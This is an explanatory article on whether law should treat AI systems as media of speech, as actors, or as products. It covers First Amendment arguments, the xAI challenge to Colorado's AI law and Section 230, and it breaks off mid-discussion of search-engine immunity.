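# AI as a Medium of Speech or as an Actor in Law and Policy

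## Two ways the law can see an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions, write software, buy goods and move money, and some of what they do hurts people. When somebody sues over the harm, or a legislature tries to prevent it, judges and lawmakers have to decide what kind of thing the system is, because most legal rules apply to a category, such as a newspaper, an employee or a toaster. One answer, the *medium framing*, treats the system's output as speech and the company behind it as a speaker, a publisher or a host for other people's words. A competing answer, the *actor framing*, treats the system as something that acts, so that the law of agents, duties or legal entities applies. People who reject both framings hold the *product view*, that an AI system is a thing a company makes and sells, and that the maker is responsible for its defects.

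How the law classifies an AI system can decide a case. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts how a chatbot accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a nonexistent news article, a university where he had never taught, and a trip to Alaska that never happened. If the accusation counts as the company's speech, the professor has to satisfy American defamation law, which depends largely on what the speaker knew or should have known. If the chatbot counts as a defective product, the dispute is about its design. Treating the chatbot as an actor would help him less, because it only wrote text, but that approach is much more natural for a similar system that can send money.

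### From text to act

A language model, the technology inside ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris" and tiny probabilities to many thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build a whole answer. Engineers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of writing until its predictions improve. They then train it further to give answers that people find useful.

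Figueroa explains that older chatbots matched a question to a template and returned snippets of existing text. A language model generates sentences that may never have existed before. This is awkward for lawyers because an employee had usually typed an older chatbot's false sentence, whereas normally nobody has written a language model's false sentence, or even read it before the user does. Figueroa adds that the models do well where their training text repeats a clear answer many times, but tend to produce something that only sounds right where the answer is disputed or changes with time.

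Suppose an online shop uses a language model for customer service. A customer complains about a broken $30 kettle, and the model outputs "refund order 4417, $300".

In one version of the story, the line appears on an employee's screen. She reads it, notices the price and refunds $30. The model made a mistake, and the shop lost a few seconds.

In the other version, the shop's programmers have connected the model to the payment system. Their software sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for the information it takes. One tool issues refunds and takes an order number and an amount. The model responds in that format with the name of the refund tool, the order number 4417 and the amount 300. This output is a *tool call*, which software carries out as a command instead of showing it to a reader. The shop's program extracts the two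 numbers and passes them to the payment system, which pays the $300 from the shop's account. The program then sends the result back to the model, which may call a second tool to email the customer about the refund.

Both times, the model itself calculated tokens. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe an email or a change to a record, but only a tool can send the email or make the change. The tool's code usually belongs to the business that built the application, though Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search. Whose computer carried out a given act is therefore a question of fact, and the answer will not always be the same company. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, teaching material from Aalto University, includes a step in which the application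 checks the request before executing it. If the shop had used that step to reject any refund above the purchase price, it would not have lost the $270.

A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an *AI agent* pursues a goal by taking steps in the world, such as buying, sending, publishing or running code. Researchers define agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires the system to keep a lasting state between interactions, make multi-step plans and act without approval at each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, includes only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own in pursuit of a broad goal. An assistant that can issue one refund and do nothing else would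 therefore be an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under the Index's.

Independence also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of user roles, from an operator, whose software acts only on request, to an observer, who watches while the software plans long tasks and makes every decision. Most agents in use today do not reach the observer level.

AI agents still do a good deal unattended. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, under human direction, OpenAI's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. With no human help, they finish 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic found that, of nearly a million tool calls by its customers around the start of 2026, 73% seemed to have a human in the loop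 in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible.

### Whose words, whose act, whose product

The mistaken refund involves three parties. The *developer* built the model, the *deployer* (the shop) put it into use, and the *user* (the customer) gave it the instruction. One party may fill all three roles. Before a court can make any of them pay, it must connect that party to what happened, which lawyers call *attribution*. The ways it can do this depend on whether the law treats the AI system as a medium or an actor.

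Some labels concern words. A *speaker* is the person whose message the words convey, like a woman who stands up at a town meeting and accuses the mayor of theft. A *publisher* issues content as its own, so if a newspaper prints her accusation, the mayor can sue both her and the newspaper. A *distributor* passes on finished copies, as a bookshop does, and in American law it is generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in them. A *host* carries other people's content and has less responsibility for it, like a café with a board where customers pin notices. In the United States, a 1996 statute known as Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

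Under any of these labels, the court has to ask whose words it is dealing with, which is hard to answer for the invented accusation against the professor. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates three possible holders of speech rights in a conversation with a chatbot: the AI system, its user and its developer. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the output is nobody's communication and therefore not protected speech, though he allows a weaker protection for AI as a tool that helps people speak. In the refund case, one can sensibly ask who is recommending "refund order 4417, $300" while the line is on the employee's screen, but authorship hardly seems to matter to the shop after the money has gone.

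To decide whose act a payment was, the law distinguishes between an agent and a principal. A *legal agent* acts for someone else, the *principal*, under that person's control and with power to bind them. For example, a shop's cashier is a legal agent and its owner is the principal, so when the cashier pays a refund, the owner has paid it, even if the owner wasn't there. A court applying this distinction asks who controlled the agent, what authority the principal had given and whether the act fell within that authority. An AI agent is not automatically a legal agent, because engineers use "agent" for a kind of software, while lawyers use it for a relationship between persons.

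The cashier is also a *legal person*, meaning a human being or entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. The limited company that owns the delivery van is one too. The refund assistant is not a legal person, and it owns nothing that could be used to pay a judgment against it. Its status could change, at least in principle. Katherine Forrest, a former judge, describes legal personhood in The Yale Law Journal as a flexible and political concept that has evolved throughout American history.

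Other labels classify the system as an object. A *product* is a thing that someone makes and sells. When a toaster catches fire, the buyer sues the manufacturer, and the court asks whether the toaster had a defect and whether the buyer got a fair warning. A *tool* is a thing that someone uses. If a roofer drops a hammer on a passer-by and the hammer has no defect, its maker isn't liable and the court looks at the roofer's conduct. People often conflate the two labels when they insist that AI is "just a tool", but the labels place liability on different parties. If the refund assistant is a defective product, the developer or whoever sold it to the shop is liable for the loss, whereas if it is a tool, the shop bears the loss itself.

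The legal consequences of a single sentence from an AI system can depend on which comparison a judge picks. In a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Margot Kaminski discusses work by Jane Bambauer on AI systems that give dangerous advice, such as a chatbot that says a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot's answer is like a passage in a book, Bambauer argues, the developer will not and should not be liable, because a federal appeals court has already refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide with the same error. If the answer is more like professional advice from a doctor, a higher duty of care may apply. Bambauer also tries comparing the AI system to a precocious child who wanders off. A court would then judge the developer's supervision, as it would a parent's, by asking what the developer had set up to find and reduce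 recurring dangers.

The same review describes Nina Brown's argument for treating defamation by chatbots as a product problem. Under her approach, courts would ask whether the developer trained the model on material full of falsehoods or failed to test it, and no one would have to prove what the developer intended.

### Why missing intent is a problem only in some fields

The technology is the same under each of these labels. Kaminski has built a theory on that fact, first alone and then with Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology and communication at Georgetown University. In *Authorship, Disrupted*, Kaminski (2017) argued that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only where the law has already made that feature relevant. The lack of a human author, for instance, causes problems for copyright law, which starts from an author, but not for electrical safety rules.

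Kaminski and Jones (2024), in *Constructing AI Speech*, developed this idea into a method they call the legal construction of technology. They examine one field of law at a time, asking what it governs, which goals it serves and which institutions run it. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that a kettle with a frayed cord is safe to use. Free-speech law deals with speech and speakers and develops mostly through court cases, and the first problem there is that no human speaker meant anything by the sentence. Content-moderation law governs communications platforms and networks and weighs harm against free expression and innovation, so the question becomes how a service handles harmful material. Risk regulation treats the assistant as a complex system that may injure people or their dignity, so officials want to know how the company tested it and addressed the dangers it found. The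 case is simplest under consumer-protection law, which aims at fair and efficient markets, because a business told a buyer something false about a kettle.

Kaminski and Jones argue that the lack of human intent causes trouble only in the first of these fields, because the law in the other three does not require finding intent behind the words.

Earlier cases about search engines illustrate the argument. In 2003, in a lawsuit brought by a company called Search King, a federal trial court in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of web pages as an opinion about their relative importance, and so as protected speech. In 2014, in a case about a Spaniard named Mario Costeja González, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Google's search results as processing of personal data. It held that Google was responsible for that processing and that a person could ask it to remove a link. Figueroa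 contrasts the two approaches to make much the same point as Kaminski and Jones, that how a court sees a technology depends on the body of law it applies.

The cases American courts hear also fit the theory fairly well. *Visible to the Court* (2026) sorts US federal court opinions that involve AI by topic. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of them, the use of AI in legal proceedings for 27%, consumer protection for 18% and data protection for 9%. Most of these disputes therefore start in fields where the first question is not what the AI system meant. Free speech is not among the study's topics, but a free-speech defence can come up in a case about something else, so the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, can still be relevant.

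The theory is weaker where fields overlap. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, an explainer from Middle Tennessee State University, points out that a court acts as part of the government when it imposes liability, so the First Amendment applies whenever the liability involves speech. A company that faces a consumer-protection or product claim over its chatbot's words can therefore raise free speech in its defence, which raises the question of intent again. The explainer also notes that people may use a single system for information, companionship, customer service or carrying out tasks in the world, and that these uses may not all get the same constitutional treatment.

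Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, would get around the problem by changing what the victim has to prove. Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* reports that Lemley would hold a company liable if it designed its system without the standard measures to reduce risk, regardless of intent. The rule seems sensible and is close to Brown's, but American courts might not be able to adopt it for speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind, because people who are unsure what the law prohibits may avoid saying things they have a right to say. In the Jotwell review, Kaminski is unsure whether a product approach to defamation can survive that reasoning, but thinks the opinion leaves some room for it.

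## The case that AI output is protected speech

An AI company can rely on the Supreme Court's concern in *Counterman* that nervous speakers will keep quiet only if the First Amendment applies to a chatbot's output. Lawyers call this question *speech coverage*. It is separate from whether the speech is ultimately protected. For example, the state can jail a con man for his sales pitch even though it consists of words.

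Defenders of First Amendment coverage for AI output make three main arguments. Listeners have a right to receive information, whatever its source. People have a right to use tools of speech, such as cameras and printing presses. And developers make expressive choices when they train a model. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) defends this position fully and combatively. Barthold made all three arguments again in September 2026 at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). Corbin Barthold wrote the paper as a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank, and has since moved to NetChoice, the technology trade group whose lawsuits led to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the precedent on which the third argument depends.

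### What coverage does to a law

A pending New York bill, S7263, would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that only a licensed doctor, lawyer or other professional may give. If a chatbot's advice is not speech in the constitutional sense, New York needs only a rational reason for the bill, and preventing harm from bad medical advice is one.

If the advice is speech, Barthold writes, a court would ask whether the New York bill is a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops speech before anybody hears it. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional. The court would also ask whether the bill treats some topics or opinions worse than others. A law that does so faces *strict scrutiny*, so the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive that test. The bill singles out medical and legal topics, and Barthold thinks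 it would fail because it would also stop a chatbot from explaining a statute or suggesting questions to ask a doctor. The state could restrict far less speech by forbidding chatbots to claim a licence they don't have.

Courts apply different rules to laws that force someone to speak. A state has some freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, such as nutrition labels, but very little to make a company recite an opinion. Courts often use a middle test, *intermediate scrutiny*, when a law burdens speech only as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Laws survive this test much more often than they survive strict scrutiny.

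Defenders of coverage say it does not amount to immunity. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that the First Amendment has never been absolute, and that the hard discussions will be about what the state can restrict and who in the chain of companies is liable. Barthold accepts that a state can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and can stop chatbots from having sexually explicit exchanges with minors. He is open to a law against chatbots trying to persuade a minor to commit suicide, and thinks California's requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line could conceivably pass strict scrutiny.

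Barthold makes some concessions, but they are small. In the same paper he objects to the part of the California law that lets individuals sue, and to what he reads as a requirement to end the conversation. He also rejects any general "duty of care" for chatbots, arguing that a duty to be careful about speech amounts to a duty to censor it. Legislators should probably know that, although protected speech can still be regulated in some cases, most of the bills now in circulation would fail on Barthold's account.

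Salib denies that AI output is protected speech, but he mostly agrees with the other side about how much protection would constrain regulators. They disagree about whether that constraint is desirable and whether the Constitution requires it. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, he argues that laws to stop AI systems from helping with pandemic viruses or attacks on infrastructure must limit what the systems output, and must apply well before any disaster. In his view, a few narrow rules might survive strict scrutiny, but the laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to.

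### The right to listen

The listener argument is based on the rights of the person who reads a chatbot's answer. The usual objection to free speech for chatbots, that a chatbot isn't a person, therefore doesn't apply. Barthold puts the argument first for this reason, and tells readers who dislike AI companies or corporate speech that they can ignore the companies' rights altogether.

The best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese communist magazine. A federal law let the Post Office withhold it unless he returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it limited the addressee's rights, even though the magazine came from a foreign government. At the panel, Barthold gave a simpler example. An American has a right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle has been dead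 for more than two thousand years and has no First Amendment rights.

Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that people have a right only to whatever information exists after the state has regulated the source. In that case, a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The book itself had no protection, but the Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for the contents of every book they sold, they would stock only what they had checked, and the public would lose access to lawful books. A developer that faces liability for any bad answer has the same incentive to make its model refuse questions, which would leave the people who wanted to ask them without answers.

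In 2017, before ChatGPT existed, Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski argued that what had come to matter most under American free-speech law was the value of speech to listeners and the need to restrain the government, and that whether the speaker is human mattered surprisingly little. They were writing about hypothetical machines that could really think. According to Salib, Massaro and Norton had already argued that nothing in existing law rules out speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI system itself. Salib replies that the Constitution gives speech rights to human beings within American jurisdiction, which excludes AI systems along with most of the world's human speakers. Barthold and Ruane don't claim rights for the system either.

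Salib objects to how much protection the listener argument would give AI output. He agrees that people have a First Amendment interest in reading what a chatbot writes, just as they do in reading a foreigner's magazine. But he places listening, like loudspeakers and theatres, in the outer region of the First Amendment, where the law protects things because they are useful for producing protected speech. Laws that affect this region face intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

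The argument depends on whether a right to hear is as strong as a right to speak when nobody with rights has spoken. Barthold points to opinions in which justices valued public access to information apart from any speaker's interest in self-expression. He also admits that his precedents are not uniform. The Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the other half of the right to speak, and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to watch obscene films at home, relied partly on the privacy of the home. Nearly all the cases he lists also involved a willing human author. These cases make it hard to deny that chatbot users have some First Amendment claim, but they do not settle how strong it is.

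### The right to use a tool

Minnesota taxed the ink and newsprint that newspapers used. When the Minneapolis Star Tribune sued, the state argued that it was regulating only the paper's use of those materials. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 because it singled out the press. At the panel, Barthold compared a language model to a video camera, which is also a tool and not a person, and argued that the state can't get around the First Amendment by regulating the tools people use to speak.

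A Minnesota bill introduced in March 2026, SF 4114, would amend the state constitution so that its free-speech right does not apply to artificial intelligence. Barthold replies that nobody thinks a printing press has rights, and that the rights belong to the people who use it. The amendment also couldn't reduce anyone's rights under the federal constitution. Ruane added at the panel that users' questions help develop the information they get from a chatbot.

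Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to turn her notes into an angry letter to the city council. She corrects two paragraphs, signs it and posts it. The letter is her speech, and a law against using chatbots to write to the council would restrict her just as a law against typewriters would. Now suppose she asks the chatbot whether her landlord can evict her in winter, with no answer in mind. Salib argues that most chatbot use resembles this second case. Users want something new from the model, so its answer is no more their speech than a human lawyer's answer would be. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, argues instead, in an essay Salib discusses, that the output of today's systems is best understood as the user's speech.

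Salib's weaker protection for tools of speech would cover a chatbot that edits, proofreads or helps someone brainstorm. In his view, the protection is weaker because a rule about a tool burdens speech only indirectly. The ink-tax case suggests a limit to this reasoning, since that tax also burdened speech only indirectly and Minnesota still lost. A general rule about data centres would no doubt survive in court even if it raised letter-writers' electricity costs, but a rule that chatbots may not draft letters about rent would target what people write. The tool argument is therefore strong where a person adopts the output as her own message and the law targets that message. It does little to protect an answer that the user only reads, for which she needs the listener argument.

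### The developer as editor

The third argument gives rights to the companies, and it is the most disputed. It starts from *Moody*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social-media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but a majority also said that a company engages in expression when it chooses and ranks posts for a feed, much as a newspaper does when it picks which letters to print. Barthold extends this reasoning to language models, because their developers choose what the model learns from and how it should behave.

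The most detailed account of these choices is in a lawsuit brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how a model is built, stage by stage. Engineers first decide which sources to include in the training text. They then show the model sample questions with ideal answers, and somebody has to decide, for example, whether the ideal answer to a question about climate change and wildfires is a bare summary of findings or something more cautious and political. Next, people or other software rank the model's answers by the developer's rubric, and developers may differ on whether to reward or penalise bluntness. Developers also write a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives with every query, and they may add filters that block certain answers.

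xAI gives a simplified example about basketball. Suppose that training leaves a model with a link of strength 0.6 between the player Nikola Jokić and basketball, and one of 0.3 for his rival Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. Asked for the best player, the model names Jokić. A developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes Jokić's team could train the model further on selected text until the second link reached 0.9, and the model would then name Gilgeous-Alexander. Real models don't store one neat number for each pair of words, but developers can push a model towards an opinion in roughly this way. When Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google for its choices, and Google changed them. Barthold takes the episode as proof that people already regard these outputs as expressive.

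Salib thinks that treating AI output as the developer's speech confuses building a speaker with speaking. A video-game designer can put a story into a game, but the developer of a general chatbot wants a system that can produce almost any sentence, including ones on subjects the developer knows nothing about and opinions it would reject. He suggests asking a model for its favourite number, since nearly all of the infinitely many possible answers will differ from the favourite of the person who built it. Parents shape how a child talks, too, but we don't treat the child's remarks as theirs. He also thinks it doesn't matter that the developer is a corporation, because corporations have speech rights so that human beings don't lose theirs by joining together, and here no human being has spoken.

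Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a more exact rule, that something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. A programmer who writes code to display "Vote no" knows what the screen will show, but one who trains a model has only a set of probabilities and can't be certain what will come out. Austin and Levy write mainly about social-media companies, and their standard example is a company that bans hate speech and enforces the ban with machine learning. Because the software makes mistakes, the company is bound to publish some hate speech, and it can't know when or where. They conclude that such output isn't the programmer's speech and falls outside the First Amendment. They also stress that the majority in *Moody* tied its remarks about feeds to an incomplete factual record, which leaves lower courts room to examine how the software works.

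Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in *Moody*. In a concurring opinion, she asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which posts are hateful. Barrett left the question open, and her concurrence doesn't bind other courts. But a federal judge in Florida relied on it in 2025 when she declined to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's words were speech.

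Barthold replies that in *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they had admitted almost every group that wanted to march and hadn't edited the groups' messages. He also notes that a photographer points the camera but the camera produces the image, and that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land. Newspaper editors choose articles on a hunch, as a favour or to please an advertiser, and Barthold argues that no one wants judges to decide which of those choices were expressive enough. He proposes that if a human made a choice at any point in the process, however far back, the court should look only at whether the final product is expressive.

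These replies answer Barrett's question better than they answer Austin and Levy. Pollock could look at the canvas before letting anyone hang it, and the photographer can throw away a bad picture, but a chatbot company normally sees an answer after the user does, if at all. Barthold's comparison with a library is closer, since no librarian has read the whole collection, but every book in it had an author who knew what it contained.

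However, the certainty rule seems to exclude too much. Suppose a campaign group trains a chatbot to argue for abolishing the death penalty. The group can't predict the chatbot's exact words, but it knows which side the chatbot will take. If a state ordered the group to make the chatbot neutral, almost everyone would see the order as an attack on the group's opinion. Yet under Austin and Levy's rule, the output would not be protected as the group's speech.

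The claim to protection is stronger for a developer's instructions than for the sentences a model produces. xAI quotes a system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Employees wrote that instruction, so a law requiring the opposite would override a human decision about expression. But nobody at any company decided that a chatbot should accuse a particular law professor of harassment in Alaska, so that accusation is much harder to see as an editorial judgment. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took roughly this middle position at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel. She argued that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it isn't, and that the difficulty is telling which is which. Her view fits how companies build models better than Barthold's or Salib's, though it is less tidy.

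### xAI against Colorado

xAI put the editorial argument before a federal court on April 9, 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. The 2024 law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Developers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to disclose the risks they knew of. Each violation could cost $20,000.

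xAI's best argument is that Colorado chose between two views of fairness when it excluded from its definition of discrimination uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The company says the state was forcing it to rebuild Grok around the official view. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI describes developing a model as an expressive act. It relies on *Moody* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings. If those precedents apply, the law faces strict scrutiny.

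It is doubtful that they apply, because the law was about decisions. The National Association of Attorneys General, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, understood it to cover predictive systems that make decisions, not systems like ChatGPT that create content. xAI answers that the law covered any content, prediction or recommendation used as a basis for a consequential decision, and that its customers use Grok to screen CVs and help process mortgages. That may bring Grok under the law, but it also weakens the comparison with a newspaper, because rejecting a mortgage application does not express an opinion about diversity. Barthold himself accepts that a state can ban the use of a language model to discriminate in hiring, although he would not let it use that as a pretext to dictate what goes into or comes out of the model. Colorado's duty of care for developers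 falls somewhere between banning a discriminatory use and dictating a model's content.

Some of xAI's evidence also weakens its own case. The company describes a test in which a blogger told four chatbots that he needed petrol from a station 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive. Three answered "Walk" and Grok answered "Drive", which is correct because the car has to be at the pump. xAI infers that the other models have an environmental bias. A simpler explanation is that they got a trick question wrong, in which case nobody at those companies chose the answer, and the example supports Austin and Levy. Elsewhere xAI asserts that the details of how Grok works are irrelevant to the lawsuit, whereas Austin and Levy think the constitutional question depends on how the software works.

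No judge has ruled on any of this. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Three days later the court granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado to suspend enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the pause came about because the legislature was likely to replace the law, and had nothing to do with the merits. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law centred on transparency and consumer rights that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

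The lawsuit remains unresolved. The National Law Review reports that the court's order requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the old law or its replacement. Business groups were still asking the attorney general in late October to revise the proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new statute drops many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of its claims moot.

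A second xAI case has not settled the question either. In July 2026 the company challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts, arguing that the ban restricts speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed. So either the editorial argument or the lawsuit's political backing has influenced at least one state legislature, but the argument has not yet won a ruling in either case.

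### The European comparison

In Europe, much less depends on whether the right to free expression covers AI output. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so the listener argument has a basis in the text and doesn't have to rely on old cases about magazines and booksellers. But the same article allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a recognised aim such as protecting health or other people's reputations, and are necessary in a democratic society. A European judge can agree that Article 10 covers a chatbot's answer and still uphold a law that restricts it, if the restriction is proportionate.

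A Florida bill, SB 482, would have made companion chatbots remind minors every hour that they are not human. Barthold argues that an American court should apply strict scrutiny, because the lenient test for factual disclosures applies only to commercial transactions and the prevention of deception. He thinks an hourly reminder goes too far even under the lenient test, and compares it to Europe's cookie pop-ups. Under Article 10, a court could go directly to whether the benefit to children justifies the nuisance and the interference.

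Winning the threshold question matters much more under the American system than under the European one. This may explain why Salib and Austin and Levy put so much effort into keeping AI output out of full First Amendment protection, even though many legislators are worried about a fairly small set of dangerous answers. The European approach has a drawback too, because when judges weigh each restriction, a company is less certain what a hostile government can make its chatbot say.

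### Systems that act

All three arguments concern text that somebody reads. At the panel, Barthold called the case for protecting chatbot output fairly straightforward but agreed that it gets complicated with agents. Ruane asked how, if at all, the First Amendment applies when an AI system makes a mistake buying someone's airline tickets.

Barthold's paper does consider one group of agents, those that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He concedes that agents might become so remote from human input that no developer's editorial right is involved. He would still rely on the listener's right, because he wants to read what the agents write to one another. That argument works for Moltbook because the agents there produce posts, but it would not work for an agent that empties a bank account, since doing so produces nothing to read.

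Barthold also limits his wider discussion to defending AI "as a medium of expression", which he says could be an ordinary new medium or an extraordinary one that will change what people think. In a footnote he considers a superhuman AI that wants to harm people, but sets the idea aside as speculative. Salib starts from that danger and expects systems that make and carry out long plans without a person directing each step, so the two are partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

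The shop's mistaken refund shows the limits of each argument. When "refund order 4417, $300" appears on an employee's screen, she is a listener who can weigh the information and reject it, but the same output sent as a tool call has no listener. The shop is using a tool, but to pay a customer rather than to speak, and it would be odd to call the overpayment an editorial judgment by the developer. A state that required human approval for large automatic refunds would be regulating payments, much as it does when it regulates a bank.

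The division won't always be this clear, because agents also write emails, publish posts and produce code that a person can either read or run, and courts have several tests for separating speech from conduct. But if the shop's assistant pays out $300 and then emails the customer to explain why, the defenders of coverage have made a case for protecting the email and have not offered one for the payment.

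## AI companies as hosts or publishers of what their systems say

If a company sued over its chatbot's words can't win on the First Amendment, it may have a simpler defence, that somebody else provided the words. In the United States that defence comes from Section 230. Companies like it because a judge who accepts it can end a case at the start, before anyone has to hand over documents or testify. No American court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's text, but the statute's wording and a few related cases give a fairly good idea of how one would rule.

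### What Section 230 requires

Congress passed Section 230 after two lawsuits had made it safest for early online services to moderate nothing. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe, which did not review the forums it carried, to a bookshop, and CompuServe won. In 1995 a New York judge treated its rival Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous post that accused a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote the statute so that a service could remove some bad posts without becoming liable for the ones it missed.

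The statute's main sentence bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that lets many people reach a server, so search engines, social networks and chatbots all seem to qualify. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that rulings treating a chatbot as a product could cast doubt on whether chatbots qualify. That doubt seems slight, since an online service can be both a product and an interactive computer service.

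The statute blocks only claims that treat a company as a "publisher or speaker." The standard example is libel, which faults a company for what it published. Claims about something else, such as a product's design, can go ahead. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta for allegedly designing Instagram to addict children, according to PPC Land's *Massachusetts top court rules Meta can't hide behind Section 230* (2026). Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) says lawyers suing AI companies are likely to do the same and challenge a system's design instead of its content.

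Most of the dispute about AI under Section 230 concerns the phrase "information provided by another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same sentence, and a company that helped develop it can't treat it as provided only by someone else.

A company that meets every part of the test has more protection than a bookshop, because it keeps its immunity even if it knows a post is false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted fake adverts for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran complained to AOL but kept getting furious calls. The appeals court still ruled for AOL, reasoning that liability after a complaint would push services to delete anything that anyone objected to. The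 immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

### Who developed the words

"Develop" could cover almost anything a website does to a post, so courts needed a narrower meaning. The leading one comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, which made people looking for a flatmate answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped to develop the answers because it required the information that allegedly made the listings discriminatory. But the site kept its immunity for an open box where users could write whatever they liked. Under this test, a company develops content if it *materially contributes* to what makes the content unlawful, and supplying a neutral tool, such as a blank box, isn't enough.

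The opinion includes an example that applies closely to AI summaries. If a user's message states that a man "did not steal the artwork", a site can correct the spelling or trim the message and stay immune, but if it deletes the word "not", it has produced the libel itself.

Suppose a customer falsely writes on a forum that a plumber took his deposit and never came back. A search engine that links to the forum is immune from liability because the customer wrote the accusation.

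The search engine is also immune if it quotes the customer's sentence under the link. Courts have applied this immunity broadly to such snippets. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result showed the phrase "indecency with a child", from someone else's court case, right next to his name. Readers could easily have connected him with the crime, but a federal appeals court ruled for Google in 2016 because all the words came from a third party's page and Google had only cut and displayed them.

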